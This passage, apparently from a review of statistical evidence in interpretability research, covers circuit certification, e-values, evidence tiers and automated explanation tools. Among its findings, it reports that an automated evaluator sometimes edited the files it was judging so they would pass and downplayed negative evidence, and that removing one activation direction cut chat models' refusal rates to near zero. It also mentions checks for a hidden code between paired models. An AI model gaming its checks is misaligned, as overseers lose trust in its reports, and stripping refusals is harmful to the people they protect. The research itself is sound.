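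Accounts can also differ because of how researchers describe the numbers. Earlier work reported that networks use a few frequencies to add on a clock face but all of them to multiply, which suggested two algorithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traces the difference to the order in which researchers listed the numbers. On a clock with seven hours, the numbers 1 to 6 are all powers of 3, so a network can multiply by adding exponents, and listing the numbers in order of their exponents turns multiplication into addition. For example, to multiply 2 by 6, which are 3² and 3³ on this clock, the network adds 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5.

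A more abstract account usually leaves less probability for explanations nobody has thought of, because it covers mechanisms that would otherwise count as unknown. For example, a researcher could reasonably be more confident that a network follows the approximate remainder algorithm than that it follows the Pizza formula. But the abstract account predicts less. It doesn't specify whether the score for the right answer will fall when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, so someone who needs to know that still has to choose among the Clock, the Pizza and an unknown explanation.

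## Adding up evidence across experiments and studies

Choosing between accounts like the Clock and the Pizza usually takes more than one experiment. Each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. But a result is weaker evidence if a researcher picked it out of many, and two results together are weaker evidence than they seem if the same mistake could have produced both.

### Picking the best of many results

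Suppose a set of attention heads carries the answer on 88% of prompts, and a researcher wants to know whether the true rate is above 90% (the numbers are invented). On a sample of 100 prompts, the set has a 23% chance of scoring above 90% by luck. If the researcher tests ten equally good sets, each on a fresh sample, there is a 92% chance that the best of them scores above 90%. A best score above 90% would then be almost no evidence that any set passes the threshold, even though the researcher measured everything correctly.

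He and colleagues counted such mistakes in GPT-2 Small and in five models of the same design trained from other seeds. They tested all 16,384 combinations of 14 influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts for the two-name task, so they knew exactly how well each combination worked. They then imitated common practice by scoring every candidate set on a small sample and accepting the claim "at most k heads suffice" if any candidate beat the threshold. When the best candidate's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, samples of 100 prompts led to the false claim 38% of the time, and samples of 2,000 did so 16% of the time.

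Confusing 89.5% with 90% may do little harm, but some errors in the ten Pythia runs were larger. In those runs, He and colleagues examined 855 claims that one head fewer would be enough, all of them false for the sets their search had proposed. Samples of 100 prompts supported these claims 12% of the time. The search's own scores, from 256 prompts, supported 18% of them. These scores were wrong more often despite using more prompts, probably because the search had chosen the sets that scored best on those same prompts.

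Sparse autoencoders make the problem worse because they offer thousands of features. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for features of Pythia-70M that help predict whether a film review is positive. He took the 512 most active of 32,768 features and made a fake copy of each, called a knockoff. The copies correlate with the other features as the originals do, but carry no extra information about the reviews. A classifier trained on both gave each feature and copy a weight.

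A useless feature is as likely to get a smaller weight than its copy as a larger one. The number of features whose weights are smaller than their copies' by at least some amount therefore estimates how many useless features have weights larger by at least that amount. At the cutoff Enkhbayar used, 129 features had larger weights than their copies, and the rule would have allowed at most 11 to have weights smaller by as much. If the copies have the right statistical properties, this keeps the expected share of useless features among the 129 below 10%. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a bell-shaped distribution, which only roughly fits features that are usually zero. The result also comes from one small model and one random seed. Failing this test is only weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant, though Enkhbayar describes the other 383 features as noise or spurious correlations.

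### Stopping when the results look good

Standard tests assume that researchers decide in advance how many trials to run. Researchers who check the results along the way, and stop once they are significant, have several chances to get a significant result by luck. With five equally spaced checks, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 14% of the time, and with unlimited checks it is certain to give one eventually.

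Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies tests that stay valid however often researchers look, called anytime-valid tests, to interventions on neural networks. The basic tool is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every trial. With probability at least 95%, all of these intervals contain the true value. One way to achieve this is to divide the permitted 5% error, δ, among all possible numbers of trials n:

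δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

half-width of the interval = √(log(2/δₙ) / 2n)

The shares δₙ add up to δ, so the chance of ever making an error is at most 5%. After 2,000 trials, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.070. If the researcher had fixed the number of trials at 2,000 in advance, the same kind of interval would have been plus or minus 0.030.

Asiaee gets much narrower intervals by treating evidence as winnings in a betting game. Suppose a sceptic claims that an intervention succeeds on at most 90% of prompts. A researcher starts with $1 and bets on each trial, so that a success multiplies the money by 1.05 and a failure by 0.55. If the true rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the researcher can't expect a profit, whatever rule they use for stopping. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20 if the sceptic is right. A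 researcher who reaches $20 can therefore reject the sceptic's claim with an error rate of at most 5%.

At these stakes, reaching $20 takes 62 successes in a row, and each failure adds about 12 to the number of successes needed. To correct for testing all 144 heads of a model, the researcher can require each head to reach 144 × $20 = $2,880, which takes 164 successes in a row. Testing 144 heads instead of one therefore less than triples the number of trials a successful head needs.

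Asiaee tested five circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the two-name task in GPT-2 Small. He altered each sentence, copied in the circuit's activations from the original sentence, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. Every circuit restored 96 to 97% on average. With the betting method, it took 102 trials to establish that the 13-head circuit restores at least 90%, compared with 1,875 with the simpler intervals. Establishing at least 95% took 357 trials for this circuit and 1,545 for the 7-head circuit, whose true average was closer to 95%. In a separate check, he looked at the results every ten trials and stopped as soon as an interval excluded a chosen value. The intervals still contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level.

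The guarantee covers only the interventions a researcher specified. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half the units in one layer of an image classifier and swapped random activations in both the full and reduced networks. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but Asiaee points out that researchers can't use his method to determine which test captures the mechanism they care about.

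### Stopping rules and credences

Some Bayesians deny that stopping early is a problem. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) says that a Bayes factor doesn't depend on the stopping rule. Because the decision to stop depends only on the data already collected, its probability given those data is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out of the ratio.

The argument is correct if the likelihoods are correct. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) objects that most Bayesians use default priors, which are chosen for convenience and don't reflect how they would bet. A hypothesis such as "the success rate is above 90%" covers many possible rates, so its likelihood depends on a prior over them. If that prior is arbitrary, checking how the method performs at particular rates can reveal problems. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) identifies three senses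 in which Bayes factors can handle early stopping, and concludes that whether they do in practice depends on the models, the priors and the purpose of the analysis. A later review, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), likewise describes the claim that Bayes factors are immune to early stopping as folklore that holds only under specific conditions.

Interpretability researchers rarely have likelihoods they would bet on, so anytime-valid tests are a sensible safeguard for them. The Bayesian argument also doesn't excuse selective reporting. A reader who sees only the best of ten scores has to consider the probability that the best of ten would be that high, rather than the probability that a single score would be.

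### How much evidence a claim needs

He and colleagues worked out which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish at all, and how many trials it takes. They define a certificate as a rule that can stop after any trial and assert a claim, and that asserts a false claim with probability at most α. Whether a certificate is possible depends on the information distance, D*, between the true mechanism θ and the nearest mechanism θ′ that would make the claim false:

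D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ × KLₐ(θ, θ′) ]

wₐ is the share of trials that the researcher spends on intervention a, and KLₐ is how much one such trial raises the log-likelihood ratio of θ over θ′ on average. D* is the average evidence per trial against the rival hypothesis that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials among the interventions in the best way.

If D* is zero, a certificate can assert the claim with probability at most α, however many trials the researcher runs. An example is the pair of noisy systems described earlier, whose inputs and outputs match exactly at one delay. If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

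log(1/α) / D* trials.

For α = 0.05, the evidence has to reach 20 to 1, which has a natural logarithm of about 3.0, and each trial adds D* to the logarithm on average. The next table uses invented success rates to apply the formula to the claim that a given set of heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts. The nearest mechanism that makes the claim false has a success rate of exactly 90%.

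| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 179 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | About 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 0.00014 | About 21,000 |

When a success rate is close to the threshold, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, so a claim can be true by a wide margin and still take many trials to establish. Suppose the threshold is 90% of prompts, and the best pair of heads succeeds on 99% in one network and 90.5% in another, while no single head passes 90% in either. Both circuits have a size of two, a whole head below three. But the claim that two heads suffice needs about 500 times as many trials in the second network, because a tiny drop in the pair's success rate there would increase the circuit's size.

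He and colleagues call such jumps cliffs. They occur whenever a measure selects something by one property and then reports another, such as the size of the smallest set that passes a threshold. Their most exact example is integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness, in networks of four units. It is below 0.273 bits on one side of a cliff and above 0.870 on the other. On the high side it exceeds 0.5 bits by at least 0.37, yet the number of trials needed to confirm that it exceeds 0.5 grows without limit as the network approaches the cliff.

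### Certifying circuits in language models

The number of trials needed also depends on the logical form of the claim. One working set is enough to show that at most three heads suffice, so He and colleagues average the evidence across candidate sets instead of multiplying it. With 470 candidates, the average reaches 20 once the evidence for a single set reaches 9,400, even if every other set contributes nothing. Reaching 9,400 takes only about three times as many trials as reaching 20, because the evidence for a set grows multiplicatively with each trial. In the GPT-2 models, multiplying the evidence across candidates needed 5 to 143 times as many trials as averaging it. The averaging certificate produced no false claims in 3,600 audits. In the same kind of audit, samples of 100 prompts had failed 38% of the time.

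They then tested seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on the two-name task, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, a search proposed small sets of heads and a pilot study estimated how well they worked. Before starting the main test, He and colleagues recorded each claim and a predicted range for the number of trials it would take. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials each. The number of trials fell within the predicted range for 89% of the claims, compared with the 80% they had expected. Every certified set also passed its threshold on new prompts.

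The 220 successes don't mean that 99% of claims about circuits are true, because He and colleagues registered only claims that the pilot study supported and ran only tests they predicted they would have the resources to run. The certified claims are also narrow. Each is only that a few heads carry the answer on more than a stated share of prompts of a certain kind. It doesn't cover what the heads compute or whether other pathways could do the same job.

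Ruling out smaller circuits took many more trials. For one model and task, it took about 1,000 trials to show that no single head was enough, and 100,000 to 300,000 to show that no pair was. He and colleagues also applied the method to a safety mechanism. In five of the models, they certified with 120 to 200 trials that the model refuses fewer than 10% of harmful requests once a single direction is removed from its activations. The measured refusal rates fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%.

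### Why a certificate isn't a credence

A claim certified at α = 0.05 can be much less than 95% likely to be true. Suppose a procedure certifies every true claim and 5% of false ones, which gives a certificate a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.05 = 20. If the prior is 0.01, then out of 1,000 claims, all ten true ones receive certificates, and so do about 50 of the 990 false ones. The probability that a certified claim is true is therefore about 10/60, or 17%.

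| Prior | Credence after evidence of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 |

The actual false-alarm rate can be lower than 5%, and the credence should then be higher. In the Pythia runs, only 0.1% of audits produced certificates for the false claims. But many of those claims were off by several percentage points, so the rate would be higher for claims that were only slightly off.

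When researchers test many claims at once, the number that pass helps them judge whether each result is luck. He and colleagues used a rule that limits the expected share of false claims among those kept, even if the tests depend on one another. They kept 220 of 224 registered claims with a limit of 5.1%, which required the evidence for each to reach 224 / (220 × 0.051), or about 20. Keeping only ten would have required evidence of about 439 for each. Luck alone would be expected to produce a few successes among hundreds of attempts, so the rule requires stronger evidence for each claim when fewer are kept.

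The winnings in the betting game are an example of an e-value. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) defines an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. A likelihood ratio between two precise hypotheses is an e-value. If p is the probability of each outcome under the tested hypothesis and q is its probability under the rival, the average of q/p is the sum of p × q/p. This simplifies to the sum of q, which is 1.

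Other e-values shouldn't be used as likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule. A large e-value is evidence against the tested hypothesis, but not necessarily for any particular alternative. Chugg and colleagues give the example of supposedly random bits that a zip program can compress. Saving ten bits corresponds to an e-value of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, against the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin tosses. But this doesn't justify concluding that the bits came from the probability distribution implied by the zip format. Small e-values can also mislead, because a researcher who bets nothing ends with $1 whether or not the hypothesis is true.

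### Results that repeat one another

Suppose a mechanistic hypothesis has a prior of 0.2, and two studies each report a result with a likelihood ratio of 8. If the results are independent under both the hypothesis and its rival, the odds are 0.25 × 8 × 8 = 16 to 1, and the credence is 0.94. If the second study only repeats the first, for example by running the same code on the same network and prompts, the odds stay where they were after the first study, at 0.25 × 8 = 2 to 1, and the credence stays at 0.67.

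Most pairs of studies fall somewhere between these extremes. The correct ratio for a second result takes the first as given:

P(e₂ | H, e₁) / P(e₂ | not H, e₁)

Repeating a study on new prompts can rule out chance, but not a flaw in the method that recurs every time. Suppose a result has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Suppose also that half of that 0.1 comes from chance and half from a recurring flaw, such as an ablation that damages the whole network. If a true hypothesis that passed once would pass every time, even unlimited repetition raises the likelihood ratio only from 8 to 0.8 / 0.05 = 16.

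| Second source of evidence | Total ratio | Credence from a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | 8 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited repetition on new prompts, same method | 16 | 0.80 |
| One independent result from another method | 64 | 0.94 |

In this example, one result from an independent method is worth more than any number of repetitions.

E-values let researchers combine results cautiously when they don't know how much the results overlap. The average of several e-values is always an e-value, because each has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, and so does their average. Two e-values of 8 therefore average to 8. If the studies used independent data, researchers can multiply the e-values instead and get 64. Chugg and colleagues explain that this holds even if the second team ran its study only because the first result looked promising. P-values don't allow this.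 *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* lists living meta-analysis, in which researchers keep adding studies to a running total, as one use of the method.

The combined evidence has to include negative results. If a third independent team got a negative result, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22, the credence would be 0.78 instead of 0.94. A reader who never hears of the third study can't make this correction. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for the negative results, replications and partial findings that now get lost in forum threads and private messages.

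### Triangulation and induction heads

Researchers triangulate when they test one claim by several methods that could fail in different ways. *Verdicts*, a web page that sets out a scheme for grading mechanistic claims, names induction heads as the strongest case in interpretability. These are attention heads that continue repeated sequences, like the second-layer head described earlier. Each of five kinds of evidence for induction heads leaves a different doubt:

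| Evidence | What could mislead researchers |
|---|---|
| The head attends to the word that followed last time | The attention might not affect the output |
| Its weights combine with an earlier head's to find that word | The network might not use this ability |
| Such heads appear abruptly during training | Something else might have changed at the same time |
| Searches find them in many models | The search might pick out a superficial pattern |
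| Removing them harms the behaviour | The removal might cause general damage |

A sceptic could explain away any one of these five findings, but explaining away all of them would require either several separate accidents or one mistake that could affect weights, attention, training and behaviour alike. The likelihood ratios may not be fully independent, since the same community ran the studies and expected the same answer, but multiplying them is much more reasonable here than it would be for results from five variants of patching.

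*Verdicts* states that methods corroborate each other only if their assumptions differ. It also recommends measuring how much the components they identify overlap and placing the most trust in components that every method finds. This is sound as long as the methods do differ, since a shared bias could also lead them all to the same components.

The agreement supports the claim that these heads exist and help to continue sequences, but it doesn't show that a few of them are enough to do the task. In the ten Pythia runs, He and colleagues found no set of fewer than twelve heads that was enough for a task of this kind, although two to four were enough for choosing verbs and pronouns.

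### Graded verdicts

*Verdicts* uses tiers instead of probabilities. It argues that a score like 0.73 suggests more precision than the evidence supports, and hides the difference in kind between a claim supported by one causal experiment and one supported by several converging lines of evidence. The scheme borrows from medicine, where reviewers grade evidence from very low to high and have stated reasons for raising or lowering the grade.

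| Tier | Main evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A testable claim and at least one measurement | A feature that seems to represent nouns, before anyone ablates it |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism matters more than removing random parts of the same size | The GPT-2 circuit for the two-name task |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is also enough for the behaviour and mostly specific to it | The GPT-2 heads that suppress copying |
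| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result extends to new prompts or models | Induction heads |
| Validated within scope | Researchers have explained every component, confirmed a new numerical prediction and tested the claim's limits | A small transformer that adds on a clock face |

A claim must meet every condition of a tier to enter it, and new evidence can move it down. The claim about the two-name circuit, for instance, moved down when researchers found that the circuit's score depends on the kind of ablation. Two verdicts lie outside the ladder. "Disconfirmed" means that a prediction failed or that the result came from the measuring procedure. "Underdetermined" means that rival accounts make the evidence about equally probable. For example, a circuit that fills in a program's documentation might track the variables' names or might just copy from a fixed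 position.

Researchers can use the tiers to decide which experiment to do next, which a bare probability doesn't show. But the tiers leave out the prior, so a surprising claim and an obvious one get the same rating if they have the same experiments behind them. The scheme also rates a claim no higher than its weakest kind of evidence allows, so unreliable measurement keeps it at "proposed" whatever else supports it. Under Bayes' rule, a bad measurement has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it contributes almost nothing but doesn't weaken the evidence from other measurements.

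The top tier also shows why a verdict shouldn't replace a credence. According to *Verdicts*, researchers have explained every weight matrix of the transformer that adds on a clock face. But in later work described in the previous section, researchers found that earlier accounts had left the hidden layer unexplained, and they questioned whether the pure Clock algorithm occurs in such networks at all. Someone who had stated a credence of 0.9 would have allowed a 10% chance that the claim was wrong. To learn what probability to assign to the claims in each tier, researchers could record how many of them later fail.

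### Probabilities from rules

Lan and colleagues suggest a more formal system. Researchers would draw a graph that links each claim to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, software would lower the score of every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims.

Such a graph would help to prevent double counting. Suppose the two results worth 8 both rely on one assumption, in which a reader has a credence of 0.9 after seeing the results. If the assumption holds, the credence in the hypothesis is 0.94. If it fails, both results become worthless and the credence returns to the prior of 0.2. The overall credence is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.87. If the reader later learns that the assumption is false, the credence falls all the way to 0.2. Had each result relied on a separate assumption, losing one would have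 left it at 0.67. (These numbers are illustrative.)

To calculate the scores, Lan and colleagues propose probabilistic soft logic, which assigns statements values between 0 and 1 and connects them with weighted rules. In their example, rules link the damage from removing each connection in a circuit to the claim that the circuit is minimal. However, these values are degrees of truth, not credences. A circuit with one unnecessary connection in ten might be minimal to a degree of 0.9, but a researcher who knows about that connection should have a credence of 0 that the circuit is strictly minimal. Degrees of truth also combine differently from probabilities. In soft logic, two statements with values of 0.5 have a joint value of 0, whereas two independent claims with probabilities of 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.25.

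Some of the alternatives Lan and colleagues list, such as Bayesian networks and Markov logic networks, do produce probabilities, but someone still has to supply the strength of each link. Lan and colleagues accept this limit and treat the scores as suggestions that people may ignore. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

Readers can tell whether two studies share an assumption only if the studies state their assumptions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers to find the conditions under which each paper's evidence would support its causal claim. The papers covered circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, probes and matching networks to algorithms. For example, a patching study's claim may depend on the assumptions that its circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't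 activate a dormant one, and that its score measures the behaviour of interest.

| What Lin and Liu looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section devoted to these assumptions, or some discussion of them | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could show an assumption to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A performance score used in place of stated assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions both studied how such scores fail. Lin and Liu also describe an unstated assumption in studies of sparse autoencoders, which had relied on the idea that the method recovers a network's own features. Other researchers then compared autoencoders of different sizes and found that about a third of the features in the larger one were missing from the smaller one.

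The audit is good evidence that prominent papers leave these assumptions implicit, but poor evidence of how common this is, because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and a single coder judged them. They later had two people code 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found a section in the main text. They also agreed only weakly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as using a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they settled the coders' disagreements.

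Lin and Liu want authors to state whether a paper makes a causal claim, what strategy supports it, which assumptions it needs, and how the conclusion would change if those assumptions failed. They also want authors to test an assumption or say what would count against it. Authors might well fill such sections with standard phrases, but even a plain list of assumptions would let a reader see that two studies depend on the same assumption about patching, and avoid multiplying their likelihood ratios.

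### For and against numbers

Numerical credences are useful largely because they make mistakes visible. Someone who calls two studies "strong converging evidence" may be treating them as independent without noticing, but moving from 0.2 to 0.94 because of those studies requires them to justify multiplying the odds by 8 a second time. With numbers, readers can also tell whether they disagree about the prior or about the evidence, and can check later whether claims they gave a credence of 0.8 turned out to be true about 80% of the time. Tiers allow these checks only if someone attaches probabilities to them.

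The case against them is that most of the inputs are guesses. Researchers have measured few of the error rates they need, can't calculate how probable a result would be under an explanation nobody has thought of, and often don't know how far two studies overlap. A final figure can hide these gaps, and people may quote it without the conditions it depends on. A claim might also be true of a network on one kind of prompt and not another, in which case a single number for "the circuit" has no clear meaning.

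These objections are stronger against reporting one precise figure than against doing the calculation. A researcher can state the claim's scope, the likelihood ratio of each result and the assumptions behind it, and give a range for the credence. Readers with different priors can then update for themselves. For the two results with likelihood ratios of 8, a reader who doesn't know how much they overlap should report a credence between 0.67 and 0.94. If the overlap depends on whether both teams used the same kind of ablation, repeating one study with a different kind would narrow that range more than repeating it unchanged.

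## Explanations proposed and judged by automated tools

Researchers increasingly use language models to propose explanations of neural networks, and sometimes to judge those explanations. This produces far more explanations than people have time to check. A tool's report is evidence like any other result, and it has its own false-alarm rate.

### How the tools choose an explanation

Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source pipeline in which language models describe each feature, and five new ways to score the descriptions. The usual score measures how well a description predicts which text activates the feature. Korznikov and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder got 0.90 on a score of this kind, barely more than a partly random one.

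A label can also fit most of the texts that activate a feature and still mislead people, because the feature may be inactive on many other texts that match the label. Suppose a collection has 300 texts about Russia, and a feature labelled "Russia" is active on 100 texts, 90 of them about Russia. The label is right for 90% of the texts that activate the feature, but the feature misses 70% of the texts about Russia. Lan and colleagues note that more specific features can activate in place of the general one in some cases, and recommend checking how many examples of the concept activate the feature.

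AI agents can also run experiments. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm, and suggested some methods. The agent proposed a hypothesis, wrote a plan, ran experiments in a notebook, decided whether the results supported its hypothesis and reported its conclusions. Nobody knows the answers to these questions, so nobody can calculate how often the agent was right. In *AuditBench*, where the answers are known, the AI investigator succeeded in 58% of attempts with its best tool.

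Other tools translate activations into text. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using a set of activations paired with questions and answers. This requires researchers to know something about what the training activations contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that requirement by training two models together:

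1. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's earlier layers, reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

The measure of success is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions recover:

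share recovered = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

Both models first learn from summaries of ordinary text, which brings the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. Full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The selection rule rewards descriptions that are informative to the reconstructor, but doesn't require them to be true or even readable. The early training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far keep them readable.

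Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers. Performance improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The descriptions also contained false claims about the text the model was reading. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat while the reconstructions improved. A better reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that a particular claim is true.

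### Updating on a report that might be wrong

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and translations of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. Let H be the hypothesis that the model replied in Russian because it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. Let E be the claim that the activations in the middle of the prompt represent the user as a Russian speaker.

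Bayes' rule tells the researcher what to believe after learning E. But the researcher has learned only that a fallible tool produced a text that mentions Russian. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, covers this situation. If q is the researcher's credence in E after reading the report, then:

P′(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q)

Suppose H has a probability of 0.8 if E is true and 0.1 if it is false, and the report leaves the researcher with a credence of 0.7 in E. The new credence in H is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59. Treating the report as certain would have given 0.80. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

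The researcher can't simply use the tool's accuracy as q. Suppose the tool mentions Russian in 70% of cases where E is true and 30% of cases where it is false, and the researcher's credence in E was 0.2 before the report. Then q is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37. The report raises the credence in H from 0.24 to about 0.36, a much smaller increase than the one to 0.59 that results from setting q to 0.7.

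Jeffrey's rule also assumes that the report affects the probability of H only through E. If the text had also described a plan to reply in Russian, it would have been direct evidence about H, and the researcher would have had to revise the 0.8 and the 0.1 too.

### Re-running thirty studies

For a study by a research agent, E might be the claim that the experiment gives the reported result. Bai and colleagues tested claims like this for 30 interpretability studies. Agents produced 20 of the studies, ten by replicating published work and ten by investigating open questions, and people produced the other ten. An automated evaluator read each study's plan, code and report, and ran the code. Separately, it tried to reproduce the results without seeing the report, and it tested whether the findings held for new models or data.

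| What the evaluator found | Rate |
|---|---|
| Outputs with at least one failure of reproducibility | Over 90% |
| Outputs with at least one failure of coherence | 80% |
| Average failure rate on checks of the code | 60% |
| Average failure rate on checks of consistency | 27.3% |
| Code that didn't follow the plan | 23.3% |
| Choices or conclusions without enough justification | 23.3% |
| Effects too small to support the conclusion | 6.7% |

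The most common failure of consistency was a lack of error bars or statistical tests. Some failures were more serious. One agent wrote that its results "strongly supports" a circuit for the two-name task, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the network's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. Another claimed to have found the circuit that recognises unanswerable questions, but ablating that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. The human work had problems too, such as one project that had published no code for two of the experiments in its paper.

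The 90% includes failures that don't make a finding false. The code checks count repeated or unnecessary blocks as failures, and agents often fixed an early error later in the same notebook. The evaluator ran three times, and a failure in any run counted. Failing some reproducibility check is therefore only weak evidence against a study, because nearly all of them failed one. A contradiction between a study's conclusion and its own numbers is much stronger evidence against the conclusion.

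Human experts used the same checklists and agreed with the evaluator on more than 80% of the checks. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since two judges who each randomly marked 27% of the checks as failed would agree on about 61% of them. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator could read only the report or couldn't run the code. The experts also rated the evaluator's judgments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were three of the study's authors, and only one of them examined any given output.

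### Fluent wording without evidence

A well-written explanation can be persuasive even when it is false. When Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, the translation of its activations into words named a royal chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such translations were right more often about a text's theme than about names or quotations. People can check these claims against the text, but they usually want to know what the model is inferring or planning, which they can't check this way.

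One indirect check is to delete a claim from the description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

A better check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

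That edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, and the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations. This is good evidence that the description captured something about the reward that influenced the answer.

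Testing an explanation's predictions can also reveal that it is false. The translations in the Russian case led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found such data. Few other explanations would have led them to look for it, so finding it is strong evidence that the translations were informative in this case. But the paper presents selected case studies, so we can't tell from them how often such leads are wrong.

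### One model as author and judge

If the same model writes and judges an explanation, it may make the same mistake in both steps. The verbaliser and the reconstructor start as copies of one model and train together, so they could develop a private code in which words don't have their usual meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. They got much worse when the researchers shortened the descriptions to two or three sentences, which confirms that the test can detect a loss of information.

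To check the work of research agents, Bai and colleagues had the same model repeat it in a fresh session without access to the report, so that it couldn't copy the conclusions. This exposed a problem in a study of how a model predicts acronyms. The report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the repeat gave 0.72 in all three runs. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it, and the human expert had missed this.

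Starting the evaluator in a fresh session removes the report from its context, but the model may still have the same biases. In early tests, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was judging so that they would pass, against its instructions. It also played down negative evidence when the instructions were ambiguous. Restricting its access to the files and tracking changes can prevent or catch the edits, but researchers would need human judges or models from other families to catch biased judgment. The study used only one model as evaluator, so we can't tell from it how much a different one would help.

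A human check of an automated judge also has to test the claim it is used to support. Two of the researchers who developed the activation translations graded 186 of them by hand and agreed with an automated grader 97% of the time about whether the text referred to an evaluation. This is good evidence that the grader read the translations correctly, but not that the translations were true.

### Mistakes that tools share

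Agreement between tools is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two tools each answer 20% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If both are wrong on 15%, an agreed answer is right only 83% of the time, barely better than the answer of one tool. (These rates are invented.)

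The activation translations generally agreed with the features that sparse autoencoders found. But both methods learn by reconstructing activations, so both can pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use. Researchers can measure this risk by running both tools on networks with known mechanisms and counting how often they are both wrong at once. The studies of planted quirks described earlier suggest that such comparisons can be informative, because activation oracles and the logit lens seemed to struggle with different models.

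People and tools can also miss the same problems. In the re-execution study, human experts found 87 failures. The evaluator found 67 of these and 51 others, or 118 in total. If the evaluator was equally likely to find any failure, it found about 77% of them all (67/87). There were then about 153 failures, including about 15 that neither the experts nor the evaluator found. If both tended to miss the same subtle problems, they missed more than this. The calculation also assumes that all the reported failures were real.

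### Hypotheses that change to fit the results

An agent can revise its hypothesis after every experiment with almost no effort, and end with one that fits all the results because it was revised to fit them. One way to guard against this is to record each hypothesis and its predictions before the experiment, keep every version, and test the last one on new data. This seems to work for narrow claims, such as those about circuits that He and colleagues recorded in advance and later confirmed on new prompts.

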